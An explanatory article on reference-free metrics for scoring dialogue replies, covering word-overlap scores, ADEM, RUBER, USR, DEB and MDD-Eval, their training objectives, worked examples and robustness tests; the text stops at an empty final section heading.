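# Reference-free dialogue evaluation metrics and their robustness

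## How a reply can be scored without a gold reply

A reference-free dialogue metric is a trained model that reads a conversation so far (the context) and a candidate for the next turn (the reply), and scores the quality of the reply. Sometimes it is also given a fact that the reply ought to use. Older metrics also need a gold reply, written by a person, to compare the candidate with. Chatbot developers use reference-free metrics to compare versions of a system during development, when paying people to rate every version would cost too much and take too long. Most of the trained metrics date from 2020 to 2022. Developers can now do the same job by asking a general language model to rate a reply.

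### Many good replies, few shared words

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who tells an emergency line, "I would like to report a break-in." The gold reply is "When was this break-in?", but the dispatcher could just as well say "I will send someone right away", or ask "Is the perpetrator still inside the house?", "Was anything stolen?" or "Is anyone hurt or injured?" Of these four alternatives, only "Was anything stolen?" shares a word ("was") with the gold reply.

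That is fatal for a score that counts shared words. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. For each length n it takes P<sub>n</sub>, the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the gold reply, and combines the shares:

BLEU-N = b · exp(Σ β<sub>n</sub> log P<sub>n</sub>)

Here N is the longest sequence counted, the β<sub>n</sub> are weights, and b is a penalty on replies shorter than the gold reply. With N = 2 and equal weights, the formula comes down to b times the square root of P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub>. "Was anything stolen?" has one matching word out of three and no matching pair, so its score is 0. The absurd reply "When was this photo taken?" has three matching words out of five and two matching pairs out of four, and scores √(0.6 × 0.5), about 0.55. (Practical versions smooth the zeros into very small numbers, which doesn't rescue the good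 reply.)

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, using 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu corpus of technical-support chats, with five replies to each. They dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering, was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. None of the nine automatic metrics in the study correlated significantly with the ratings on Ubuntu. Ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95.

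Even the Twitter figure was too high. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, recomputed it after deleting a speaker marker that earlier processing had left at the start of every utterance. The figure for BLEU-2 dropped to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, because many of the matching word pairs had contained the marker.

Embedding metrics are meant to fix this problem by comparing meanings instead of words. They give each word a vector, so that words with similar uses lie close together, and then compare the vectors of the two replies. In Liu and colleagues' study, they did no better than BLEU-2. In one example, a user writes that they have never felt sadder, and the embedding metrics give a high score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you". Liu and colleagues suspect that "happy" lay close to "welcome" in the gold reply. None of these scores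 is calculated using the context, so none can reflect the user's sadness.

Collecting more gold replies helps somewhat. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four more for each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday written conversations, and scored each candidate against the closest gold reply. The Spearman correlation of BLEU-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and the best of the eleven metrics they tried reached 0.28. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, used an easier test, distinguishing a good reply from an utterance in an unrelated conversation. BLEU-2's accuracy was 58% with one gold reply and 69% with four, where guessing gives 50%. Even five gold replies don't cover every good reply, and people have to write them all by hand.

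### ADEM and RUBER

Liu and colleagues suggested a metric that learns from data and takes the context into account. They also said that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them, in which case researchers would have to keep relying on human ratings.

ADEM, the model that Lowe and colleagues built in 2017, was a first attempt. It turns the context, the gold reply and the candidate reply into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**, and computes

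score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β

The first term is larger when the candidate's vector, multiplied by the matrix M, is more similar to the context's vector. The second term compares the candidate with the gold reply in the same way, using the matrix N. The constants α and β bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. The researchers collected human ratings of 4,104 Twitter replies and trained M and N on about 70% of them, minimising the squared difference between score and rating. On 616 replies held back for testing, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the ratings, against 0.05 for BLEU-2.

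ADEM's correlation with human ratings was 0.37 with only the context term and 0.35 with only the gold-reply term. This gives little support to Lowe and colleagues' view that having a gold reply makes the task much easier than judging from the context alone. ADEM's bigger drawback was that it needed human-rated replies for training. When the researchers left one source of replies out of training and tested on that source, the average correlation was about 0.15. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) also showed that just reversing the order of the words could distort its scores.

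*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a metric of the same name that removed the need for ratings. It has two parts, and only the first needs a gold reply. The first part compares the vectors of the reply and the gold reply. The second uses only the reply and the utterance before it. A recurrent network, which processes text word by word, turns each into a vector, and a small network maps the two vectors to a score between 0 and 1. Tao and colleagues trained this second part on about 1.4 million exchanges from a Chinese web forum to score the actual reply above one picked at random from elsewhere in the data.

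Tao and colleagues then asked nine volunteers to rate the output of two dialogue systems. The part of their metric that uses no gold reply had Spearman correlations of 0.43 and 0.42 with the ratings, and the part that uses one had 0.32 on both systems. Averaging the two parts gave 0.49 and 0.45, so the gold reply still helped, though less than the preceding utterance did. They also observe in a footnote that a model that scores a finished pair is easier to train than one that has to write the reply, which addresses the worry that judging is as hard as writing.

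The gold-reply part looks even weaker under a stricter test. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) evaluated both parts of RUBER on 90 rated replies, 13 of which were themselves the gold replies. When they removed those 13, the correlation of the gold-reply part fell from 0.29 to 0.13, while that of the other part rose from 0.29 to 0.39. The sample is small, but the drop has a simple explanation. A gold reply matches itself perfectly, so a metric that compares against it gets those cases right automatically, and developers want to know how the metric does on the others.

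### Response selection

RUBER's second part learned from a version of response selection, the task of telling the true next reply from a wrong one. Each training example pairs a context with a reply. The label is 1 if the reply followed that context in the archive, and 0 if the researcher replaced it with an utterance from an unrelated conversation, known as a random negative. Any archive of conversations can provide these examples without human ratings. A few of the labels will be wrong, because a random utterance sometimes fits the context. When Sai and colleagues had people check 500 random negatives for their 2020 dataset, 95% were irrelevant.

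Later metrics mostly feed the pair to a model like the language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The input is one sequence made up of a start marker, the context, a separator and the reply. Each layer updates every word's vector with information from all the other words. Words in the reply and the context can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas ADEM and RUBER condensed each side into one vector before comparing them. A small additional layer takes the start marker's final vector and outputs a probability p that the label is 1.

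Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one pair with label y this is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the pair is the burglary call with "When was this break-in?", label 1, and the model outputs p = 0.8. The second term of the loss is zero, so the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the model had output 0.1, the loss would have been 2.30. If the reply is instead the random negative "The museum opens at ten", label 0, and the model outputs 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is proportional to p − y. This difference is −0.2 for the true reply at p = 0.8 and +0.3 for the museum reply. Training therefore raises the true reply's score and lowers the museum reply's score, with a stronger push on the museum reply because its error was larger.

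RUBER used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The loss for a true reply and a random one is max(0, Δ − s<sub>true</sub> + s<sub>random</sub>), where Δ is the desired gap between their scores. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3 and Δ is 0.6, the loss is 0.1. Once the true reply scores at least 0.6 higher, the loss is zero and the model stops learning from that pair. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and keeps pushing the scores of true replies towards 1 and those of random replies towards 0.

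After training, the metric outputs p as its score for any new reply. This score estimates the probability that the reply is the recorded next turn rather than one taken from another conversation. It measures quality only indirectly. Replies that people really gave tend to be better than replies taken from other conversations, so a high p should indicate a good reply. How well it does so depends on the negative examples, and random ones are easy to identify. BERT's training included a task of this form, with true and random next sentences in equal numbers, and the finished model classified 97% to 98% of them correctly. A model can do well at this task by noticing shared topic words, without learning much about what makes an answer good.

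### Masked-word prediction

The other training task needs no wrong replies. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens in a text at random (a token is a word or a piece of one) and train BERT to recover the originals from the words on both sides. For each selected position, the model outputs a probability distribution over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The loss is again cross-entropy. Since each position has only one right token, the loss there reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

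Suppose we hide the last word of "When was this break-in?" in the emergency call example, treating it as one token. If the model gives "break-in" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. If it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.61. To reduce the loss across some three billion words of books and Wikipedia, the model has to learn grammar, common phrasing and a good deal about which subjects go together. Because the blank never occurs in real text, the researchers put it at only 80% of the selected positions. They put a random token at 10% and leave the original in place at the remaining 10%.

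A metric can score a reply by hiding its words one at a time and adding up the log probabilities that a language model gives to the real words. Garbled replies get low totals. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) scores replies this way to estimate how understandable and natural they are.

### What human raters judge

These metrics most often claim to measure relevance, coherence and engagingness. In practice, researchers define these qualities by the questions they ask human raters. For relevance, Lowe and colleagues asked "How on-topic is the response?" A coherent reply must also make sense as the next thing to say. If a dispatcher answered the emergency call with "Break-ins are common in films", the reply would be relevant but not coherent.

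Mehri and Eskenazi cover both by having raters judge whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation, a question they call Maintains Context. Raters give 1 if the reply ignores the conversation or changes the subject drastically, 2 if it refers back only in a limited or generic way and shifts the topic, and 3 if it is on topic and strongly acknowledges what came before. For engagingness, raters answer a question called Interesting. They give 1 to a generic and dull reply, such as "thats true . i agree .", 2 to an opinion or thought that could draw someone into the conversation, and 3 to a reply that is very interesting or offers an interesting fact.

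A reply can score well on one quality and badly on another. Mehri and Eskenazi's instructions include a sample reply about the Soviet Union sending a spacecraft to Venus. They use it as an example of a 3 for naturalness but a 1 for Maintains Context, because it answers someone asking about star signs. Relevance and overall appropriateness, however, are closely related in practice, with a correlation of 0.91 in the ratings that Zhao and colleagues collected.

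People don't agree perfectly on any of this, which limits what can be expected of a metric. On PersonaChat, a corpus in which speakers play assigned characters, the scores from pairs of raters in the USR study correlated at 0.61 for Maintains Context and 0.43 for Interesting. Those raters were dialogue researchers who had discussed the instructions after a trial round. Crowd workers given a loosely worded question can agree far less. When Lowe and colleagues asked crowd workers how specific a reply was, agreement was 0.12 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.31 when they asked how common the reply was.

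### Checking a metric against the ratings

The usual check is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. The table ranks five replies to the burglary call by human rating and by metric score. The numbers are made up.

| Reply | Mean rating | Rank | Metric score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the perpetrator still inside the house? | 4.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
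| When was this break-in? | 4.5 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| I will send someone right away. | 4.2 | 3 | 0.62 | 4 | 1 |
| OK. | 2.0 | 4 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 |
| When was this photo taken? | 1.1 | 5 | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For n items without ties the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6

A Spearman correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones. With only five items, a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement, because 21 of the 120 possible orderings do at least as well. Many papers also report the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line.

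A correlation over individual replies, as here, is a turn-level correlation. To get a system-level correlation, researchers average the ratings and the metric scores over all the replies of each dialogue system, then correlate the averages. This addresses developers' most common question, which of several systems is better. System-level correlations are much higher because averaging cancels the errors on single replies, but they are also much less trustworthy because a study rarely has more than a handful of systems. For example, ADEM's system-level Pearson correlation of 0.95 is based on four systems.

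System-level and turn-level correlations can differ widely. On PersonaChat, Mehri and Eskenazi found that F-1, which measures word overlap with a gold reply, ranked the four sources of replies exactly as people did, for a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0. Its turn-level correlation was about 0.13. Four items have only 24 possible orderings, so a random ranking would match people's one time in 24. USR also has a system-level correlation of 1.0 on those four sources, so only the turn-level correlations distinguish the two metrics.

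### Four meanings of robustness

A respectable correlation on ordinary replies doesn't show how a metric behaves on other kinds of replies. Researchers use "robust" in four different senses, and a metric can be robust in one sense but not in another.

Some tests use adversarial negatives, which are wrong replies that a person or program writes to resemble right ones, usually by reusing words or themes from the context. For example, "I would like a break in the mountains, no problem" reuses half of the emergency call but doesn't answer it. A robust metric gives this reply a low score.

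Other tests alter a reply by rule, a change called a perturbation, and check how the metric's score responds. Shuffling the words of a good reply ruins it, so the score should fall. Swapping in synonyms or dropping the final full stop does little harm, so the score should stay about the same. A metric fails this kind of test if it marks down every altered reply or never reacts to the changes.

Replies optimised for the score are a harder test of a metric, because a person or a training process searches for whatever the metric rewards. The search can find a degenerate strategy, a plainly bad way of replying that still scores well. Mehri and Eskenazi give an example using F-1 on Topical-Chat, a corpus of conversations about supplied facts. Answering every context with the ten most common tokens in the corpus scores 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model. The danger grows when developers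 use a metric to choose or train their systems, because they are then running such a search, even if unintentionally.

The last sense concerns unfamiliar domains, with no deception or tampering involved. A metric trained on small talk may be used to score technical support conversations, which are out-of-domain for it. A perfect reply there can be a single command, without the usual signs of a friendly, fluent answer. Liu and colleagues concluded from their Twitter and Ubuntu results that nobody should use a metric to evaluate systems on a new task until its scores have been compared with human judgements on that task.

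## How USR, DEB and MDD-Eval are trained and compute a score

USR, DEB and MDD-Eval all build on language models pretrained on general text, and rely on response selection and masked-word prediction. They differ mainly in the conversations they train on and the source of the wrong replies used in training. Only USR splits quality into parts and scores each one separately.

### USR's fluency score

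USR starts from RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on about ten times as much text. Mehri and Eskenazi take the smaller "base" model and adapt it to the corpus whose replies they want to score by continuing its masked-word training for one pass over that corpus's training set. For Topical-Chat, they train on the conversations without the facts that the speakers were discussing. They train a separate model on PersonaChat conversations in the same way.

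They then score a reply by hiding one word at a time and summing the log probabilities the model gives the hidden words. The context stays visible throughout, so a word gets a higher probability if it fits both the sentence and the conversation. If the reply to the burglary call is "Was anything stolen?" and the model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the logarithms add up to −2.9. For the scrambled "Anything stolen was?", the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.6, which gives a total of −10.9.

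In the paper, the formula for this score has a minus sign in front of the sum. Taken literally, it gives the scrambled reply 10.9 and the good one 2.9, so higher scores would mean worse replies. But on Topical-Chat the score correlates positively (0.33) with people's ratings of how understandable a reply is. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) also defines the same sum without a minus sign, so the sign is probably a mistake. The correlation doesn't quite prove this, because the literal formula would also favour long replies, which raters may prefer for other reasons.

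Length matters with either sign. Every extra word adds another negative number to the sum. A four-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −2.8, while a twenty-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.8 scores −4.5. The longer reply loses even though each of its words is more predictable. Salazar and colleagues also define a version that corrects for this, the pseudo-perplexity:

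pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ l<sub>i</sub>)

Here N is the number of tokens and l<sub>i</sub> is the log probability of token i. Lower values are better. The short reply gets 2.0 and the long one 1.25, which reverses their order. USR's formula does not correct for length, so its fluency score favours short replies.

Hiding words one at a time lets a model use the words on both sides when it predicts each hidden word. An ordinary language model, which calculates a sentence's probability from left to right, has little context for the first words of a reply and much more for the last. Salazar and colleagues argue that masking helps to separate fluent sentences from merely likely ones. On a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, masked-word scores from BERT and RoBERTa beat those from GPT-2, a left-to-right model, by up to 3.9 percentage points. However, masking takes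 more computation, because the model has to run twenty times to score a twenty-token reply.

Masking one token at a time also inflates the scores of rare words. The model splits words that aren't in its vocabulary into pieces, and a hidden piece is easy to guess when the rest of the word is visible. For example, if "perpetrator" is split into "perpet" and "rator", the model can still see "rator" when only "perpet" is hidden. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed this effect in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* and proposed hiding the later pieces of the word along with the piece being scored. They tested this fix on general sentences and not on USR, but any metric that masks one token at a time can have the same error.

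### USR's context and fact scores

Mehri and Eskenazi then train two copies of the fine-tuned RoBERTa on response selection. One copy, here called the context model, reads the conversation so far and the supplied fact. The other, the fact model, reads only the fact. Each outputs the probability that the reply is the true one, which USR uses as a sub-score.

The context model is meant to measure whether a reply maintains the context and whether it is interesting. The fact model is meant to measure whether the reply uses the fact, which Mehri and Eskenazi call Uses Knowledge. Because the fact model's input doesn't include the conversation, a reply can get a high fact score even if the fact doesn't fit the conversation, so the context model is needed to penalize such replies.

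On PersonaChat, the speaker's assigned character replaces the fact. The fact model's scores there had a Spearman correlation of −0.09 with ratings of Uses Knowledge, compared with 0.63 for the context model, so USR uses the context model for that quality on PersonaChat.

The downloadable release of USR was trained on Topical-Chat. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) used this release to score conversations from many other corpora. In their original tests of USR, Mehri and Eskenazi used a version fine-tuned on the same corpus it scored, so a result for "USR" may come from either version.

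### Whether dull replies score low

Mehri and Eskenazi argue that a model trained on response selection can detect dull replies because a generic reply suits many contexts, so it appears in training both as a true reply and as a random one. The model can't distinguish the two cases and often outputs about 0.5. A reply that suits only the current context will score higher.

A little probability theory makes the argument more exact. If true and random replies are equally common in training, the best possible classifier outputs

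p = P(r | c) / (P(r | c) + P(r))

P(r | c) is how often reply r follows context c, and P(r) is how often r occurs in the whole corpus. Suppose "That's true. I agree." makes up one in a thousand utterances, and is just as common after c. Then p is 0.5, as expected. A specific reply might make up one in a million utterances overall but one in ten thousand after c, which gives a p of 0.99. If a specific reply never follows c, its p is 0.

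So the argument is right that a dull reply should score below a specific one that fits. But under the same formula, a dull reply scores above a specific one that doesn't fit, and it can score well if it suits the moment. For example, agreement is more common after an opinion than after most other remarks. If "That's true. I agree." is five times as common there as elsewhere, p rises to 0.83. A reply can also have a high p without being interesting. "Yes, two brothers" is a flat answer to a question about siblings, but it is far more common after that question than anywhere else.

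The ratings only weakly support the argument. On Topical-Chat, the context model's scores correlated more strongly with Interesting ratings (Spearman 0.49) than with Maintains Context ratings (0.37). On PersonaChat the order was reversed, with 0.26 for Interesting and 0.56 for Maintains Context. The Pearson correlation for Interesting there was only 0.06.

A simpler explanation for the Topical-Chat result is that the context model may detect little more than whether a reply uses the supplied fact, which is part of the model's input. Raters were told to give the top mark for interest to a reply that presents an interesting fact. The fact model, which gets none of the conversation as input, reached 0.41, and METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also matches synonyms, reached 0.44 by comparing replies with a gold reply. Neither can measure whether a reply is too generic for the conversation.

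### Merging USR's sub-scores

Mehri and Eskenazi use human ratings to decide how to combine the sub-scores. Their raters scored each reply on five qualities (Understandable, Natural, Maintains Context, Interesting and Uses Knowledge) and then on overall quality. The researchers standardise these ratings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes scales of different lengths comparable. They then fit a linear regression to find the five weights that best predict the overall rating from the other ratings.

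The regression's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the actual overall ratings. Mehri and Eskenazi take this as evidence that the five qualities leave out nothing important. But the question about overall quality began "Given your answers above", which encouraged raters to combine their five answers. The correlation shows that they did so consistently, but it is weaker evidence that people judging replies without the list would care about the same qualities.

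Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression for each of the five people who rated Topical-Chat and found that one rater put more weight on naturalness and another on use of the fact. They present this difference as a reason to make the weights adjustable, so that a developer who cares most about natural replies can raise the weight on naturalness.

USR then applies the regression to its own sub-scores instead of human ratings. For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi use the sub-score that correlated best with ratings of that quality. On Topical-Chat, they use the fluency score for Understandable and Natural, the context score for Maintains Context and Interesting, and the fact score for Uses Knowledge. On PersonaChat, they use the context score for four of the five qualities.

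In this example, someone has just praised a basketball player's odd way of shooting free throws, and the supplied fact is about the film Space Jam. The specific reply is "I agree. Did you know that no other basketball film has earned as much money as Space Jam?" The dull reply is "That's true. I agree." The numbers below are invented, including the weights, which the paper shows only as shades of colour.

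| Sub-score | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | Combined weight | Specific reply | Standardised | Dull reply | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −40 | 20 | 0.3 | −30 | 0.5 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Context | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fact | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.15 | −1.0 |

Multiplying each standardised value by its weight and adding the results gives

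specific reply: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.60

dull reply: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.25

A reply that was average on every sub-score would get 0, so both replies are above average. The dull reply scores above 0 only because of its fluency score, which is high because the reply is short. It has 6 tokens, counting punctuation, with an average log probability of −1.67. The specific reply has 20 tokens and a higher average of −1.5.

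The table has three rows because the five weights apply to only three different inputs. The context score's weight of 0.5 is the sum of the weights for Maintains Context and Interesting. On Topical-Chat, USR uses the context score for both qualities, so it can't rate a reply as relevant but boring. A developer who raises the weight for Interesting also gives more weight to relevance.

Another problem is that the regression learned its weights from human ratings but is applied to USR's much noisier sub-scores. If people's ratings of naturalness are a good guide to overall quality, naturalness gets a large weight. USR's fluency score then gets the same weight, even if it measures naturalness badly. A regression fitted directly to the sub-scores would give less weight to the unreliable ones. This mismatch may partly explain why the context score alone agreed with the overall ratings better than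 the full USR did on PersonaChat.

Mehri and Eskenazi call USR unsupervised, which is accurate for its three neural models because they learn only from conversations. The final score, however, depends on human ratings, which were used to set the weights and choose the sub-score for each quality. These ratings come from the same study that tested USR. Only five weights were fitted, so there is little room to memorise individual ratings. But a developer adapting the final score to a different sort of conversation may need new human ratings.

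Metrics that learn more from human ratings run a larger risk of performing poorly on new examples. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Conversations* (2025) describes small regression and classification models whose scores correlated strongly with human ratings on validation data but less well on new examples. No system in the paper had a higher average correlation on the test set than Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model prompted to give ratings, though the systems did better on most individual qualities.

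### DEB

DEB has a simpler design than USR. It uses one model, produces one score and doesn't need a supplied fact. Sai and colleagues describe it as a straightforward extension of BERT. They wanted to learn how much a metric gains from training on a very large number of conversations before fine-tuning for evaluation.

The conversations come from 3.68 billion Reddit comments, posted in 256 million threads between 2005 and 2019. Sai and colleagues extracted 727 million context-reply pairs, trained on 654 million and kept 73 million for testing. They added a random negative for every true pair, so the model trained on about 1.3 billion examples. By comparison, Topical-Chat has about 248,000 utterances.

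The model is BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. In this stage it is trained on the response-selection and masked-word losses at the same time. Both tasks resemble BERT's original training, but the text is now conversation instead of consecutive sentences from books and encyclopedia articles.

Training took four days on one of Google's specialised processors. The trained model identified the true reply in the Reddit test pairs with 90% accuracy and recovered 58% of the hidden words. Its perplexity on the hidden words was 15.5, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely words.

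Sai and colleagues then fine-tuned DEB for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on DailyDialog++, their extension of DailyDialog with more relevant replies written by people. Further passes brought no benefit. They used only the response-selection loss at this stage. The training set has about 15,000 contexts with five relevant replies each, roughly 76,000 replies in total, and they drew an equal number of random replies as negatives. This stage used far less data than the Reddit stage and improved accuracy less. Accuracy at telling relevant replies from random ones rose from 73% for the original BERT to 84% after the Reddit stage and 88% after fine-tuning.

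DEB's lead over older metrics is hard to attribute to one cause, because DEB had both a newer architecture and far more training data. Sai and colleagues also trained a large version of RUBER, but they used 20 million contexts instead of the full Reddit data. They estimated that training on the full data would take more than 200 days on a single graphics card, because RUBER's recurrent network has to process words in order.

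DailyDialog++ also contains adversarial negatives, and descriptions of DEB differ on whether it was trained on them. Yeh and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned on data that includes them. In the original paper, Sai and colleagues train the standard version only on random negatives and treat training on adversarial ones as a separate experiment. The difference matters in any test that uses tricky wrong replies, since only one version was trained on such replies.

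To score a new reply, DEB turns the start marker's final vector into two raw scores, a for "valid next reply" and b for "not valid". The softmax function converts them into a probability:

score = e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

If a is 2.1 and b is −0.9, the score is 0.95. Sai and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as relevant when they calculate accuracy.

In practice, DEB's score works more like a yes-or-no answer than a grade. Sai and colleagues found that DEB scores relevant replies close to 1 and random ones close to 0. If a good reply has a gap of 5 between a and b, and a better one has a gap of 7, their scores are 0.993 and 0.999. That difference still affects a rank correlation, but it barely changes an average over a system's replies. One rejected reply with a score of 0.02 lowers the total by more than 150 times that difference. DEB's average for a dialogue system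 is therefore close to the share of its replies that the model accepts, and barely reflects how good the accepted ones are.

The fine-tuning data also contains few short, dull replies under either label. Sai and colleagues told their writers to avoid generic replies such as "Okay" or "Sure" and to write at least eight to ten words. They also avoided short replies when they drew random negatives, because such replies might suit any context. This keeps the labels clean, but it removes the examples that Mehri and Eskenazi's argument depends on. DEB's score for "OK." must therefore come mostly from its pretraining on Reddit or from generalizing from longer replies.

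### MDD-Eval's teacher

DailyDialog++ contains relevant and deliberately irrelevant replies written by people, but only for everyday small talk. Hiring people to write such replies for every other kind of conversation would be expensive, so *MDD-Eval* (Zhang, D’Haro and colleagues, 2021) uses self-training. A teacher model learns from human-labelled examples and then labels a larger collection of new ones. A student model learns from the teacher's labels, known as pseudo-labels.

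The teacher classifies replies as relevant, adversarial or random. Separating the two kinds of wrong reply gives it more to learn than labelling replies only as right or wrong. Word overlap with the dialogue is enough to rule out many random replies, but not to tell adversarial replies from relevant ones.

The new examples come from four corpora: DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues (conversations about emotional situations), Topical-Chat and ConvAI2, a modified version of PersonaChat. These contain plenty of true replies but no labelled wrong ones, so Zhang and colleagues create candidate replies in several ways. The made-up examples in the table use the burglary call, where the original reply is "I will send someone right away."

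| Method | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Word drop | Deletes some words | I send right away. |
| Word shuffle | Changes the word order | Away someone I right will send. |
| Word repeat | Duplicates some words | I will will send someone someone right away. |
| Back-translation | Translates the reply into another language and back | I'll send somebody immediately. |
| Generated reply | Has a dialogue model write a reply | What is your address? |
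| Random utterance | Takes a line from another conversation | The museum opens at ten. |
| Mask-and-fill | Hides part of the text and has a language model fill the gap | I will send flowers right away. |

RUBER and USR label each training example by how it was made, so every utterance from another conversation counts as wrong. In MDD-Eval, the teacher model labels each candidate reply based on its context. It can label a random utterance relevant if it happens to fit, and it can separate good machine-written replies from bad ones, which no rule could do in advance.

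The weak point is that the teacher is trained only on DailyDialog++, where a reviewer had checked that the irrelevant replies were grammatical. A reply with its words shuffled doesn't belong in any of the three classes. The teacher may well label it relevant because all its words fit the context, and the student would then learn to give word order little weight.

Zhang and colleagues keep a pseudo-label only if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 70%. For example, a pair with teacher probabilities of 0.85 for relevant, 0.10 for adversarial and 0.05 for random stays in the data as relevant, but they discard a pair with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but also borderline replies that could have been the most useful for training the student. It can't remove the teacher's confident mistakes, which may occur when a teacher trained on small talk labels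 a conversation full of facts. The machine-labelled collection has about 2.6 million pairs, of which the researchers used 600,000 to train the student.

### MDD-Eval's student

A student model that learns from its teacher's labels can outperform the teacher because it is trained on a wider range of conversations. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, with similar pairs mostly labelled correctly, the student can learn the general pattern and ignore the exceptions. But if the teacher always mislabels a certain kind of reply, the training labels contain no evidence of the mistake.

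Zhang and colleagues train the student on the sum of three losses:

L = L<sub>CE</sub> + L<sub>KL</sub> + L<sub>MLM</sub>

L<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the pseudo-label. It equals −ln p, where p is the student's probability for whichever of the three classes the teacher predicted.

L<sub>KL</sub> is for consistency regularisation, a technique based on the assumption that a small change to an input shouldn't change its label. The student makes one prediction for a pair and another for an altered version of it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

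KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln(p<sub>k</sub> / q<sub>k</sub>)

Here p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> are the probabilities of class k for the original and the altered pair. The divergence is 0.20 if these probabilities are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and 0 if the predictions are identical. Reducing this loss makes the student less sensitive to small differences in wording, including differences that match a particular pseudo-label only by chance.

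The KL term has to be used with the cross-entropy, because a model that gave every pair the same three probabilities would be perfectly consistent but couldn't tell good replies from bad ones. The alterations also must not make a reply worse, or the KL term would train the student to ignore the drop in quality.

L<sub>MLM</sub> is the masked-word loss. Its targets are the real words of the text, so this part of the training doesn't depend on the teacher being right. It also trains the student on the vocabulary and phrasing of all four corpora.

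For a new reply, the student produces raw scores for three classes (relevant, adversarial and random), and softmax turns them into probabilities. MDD-Eval's score is the probability of "relevant". For example, raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so the score is 0.79. The score doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split between the other two classes. A developer could look at that split to investigate why a reply scored badly, but the metric doesn't report it.

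None of the three classes is for boring replies, which probably explains why "I do n't know" gets a high score in a case study by Zhang and colleagues. An admission of ignorance can follow almost any question, and it resembles neither a random utterance nor a reply that misuses words from the context.

### The three metrics compared

Of the three metrics, only USR is meant to measure engagingness, and it uses the same context score for engagingness and relevance.

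| | USR | DEB | MDD-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conversations | Topical-Chat or PersonaChat, whichever it is to score | Reddit, then DailyDialog++ | DailyDialog++ for the teacher; altered and original pairs from four corpora for the student |
| Source of labels | True and random replies; human ratings for the final weights | True and random replies on Reddit; relevant replies written by people, and random ones, in DailyDialog++ | Replies written by people for the teacher; the teacher's pseudo-labels for the student |
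| Training objective | Masked words, then response selection; linear regression for the weights | Masked words and response selection together, then response selection alone | Three-way classification for the teacher; cross-entropy, KL consistency and masked words for the student |
| Output | Three sub-scores and their weighted sum | Probability that the reply is a valid next turn | Probability that the reply is relevant |
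| Qualities covered | Understandable, Natural, Maintains Context, Interesting, Uses Knowledge | Relevance and coherence, as one score | Relevance and coherence, as one score |

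## Metrics trained on other signals, and prompted language models

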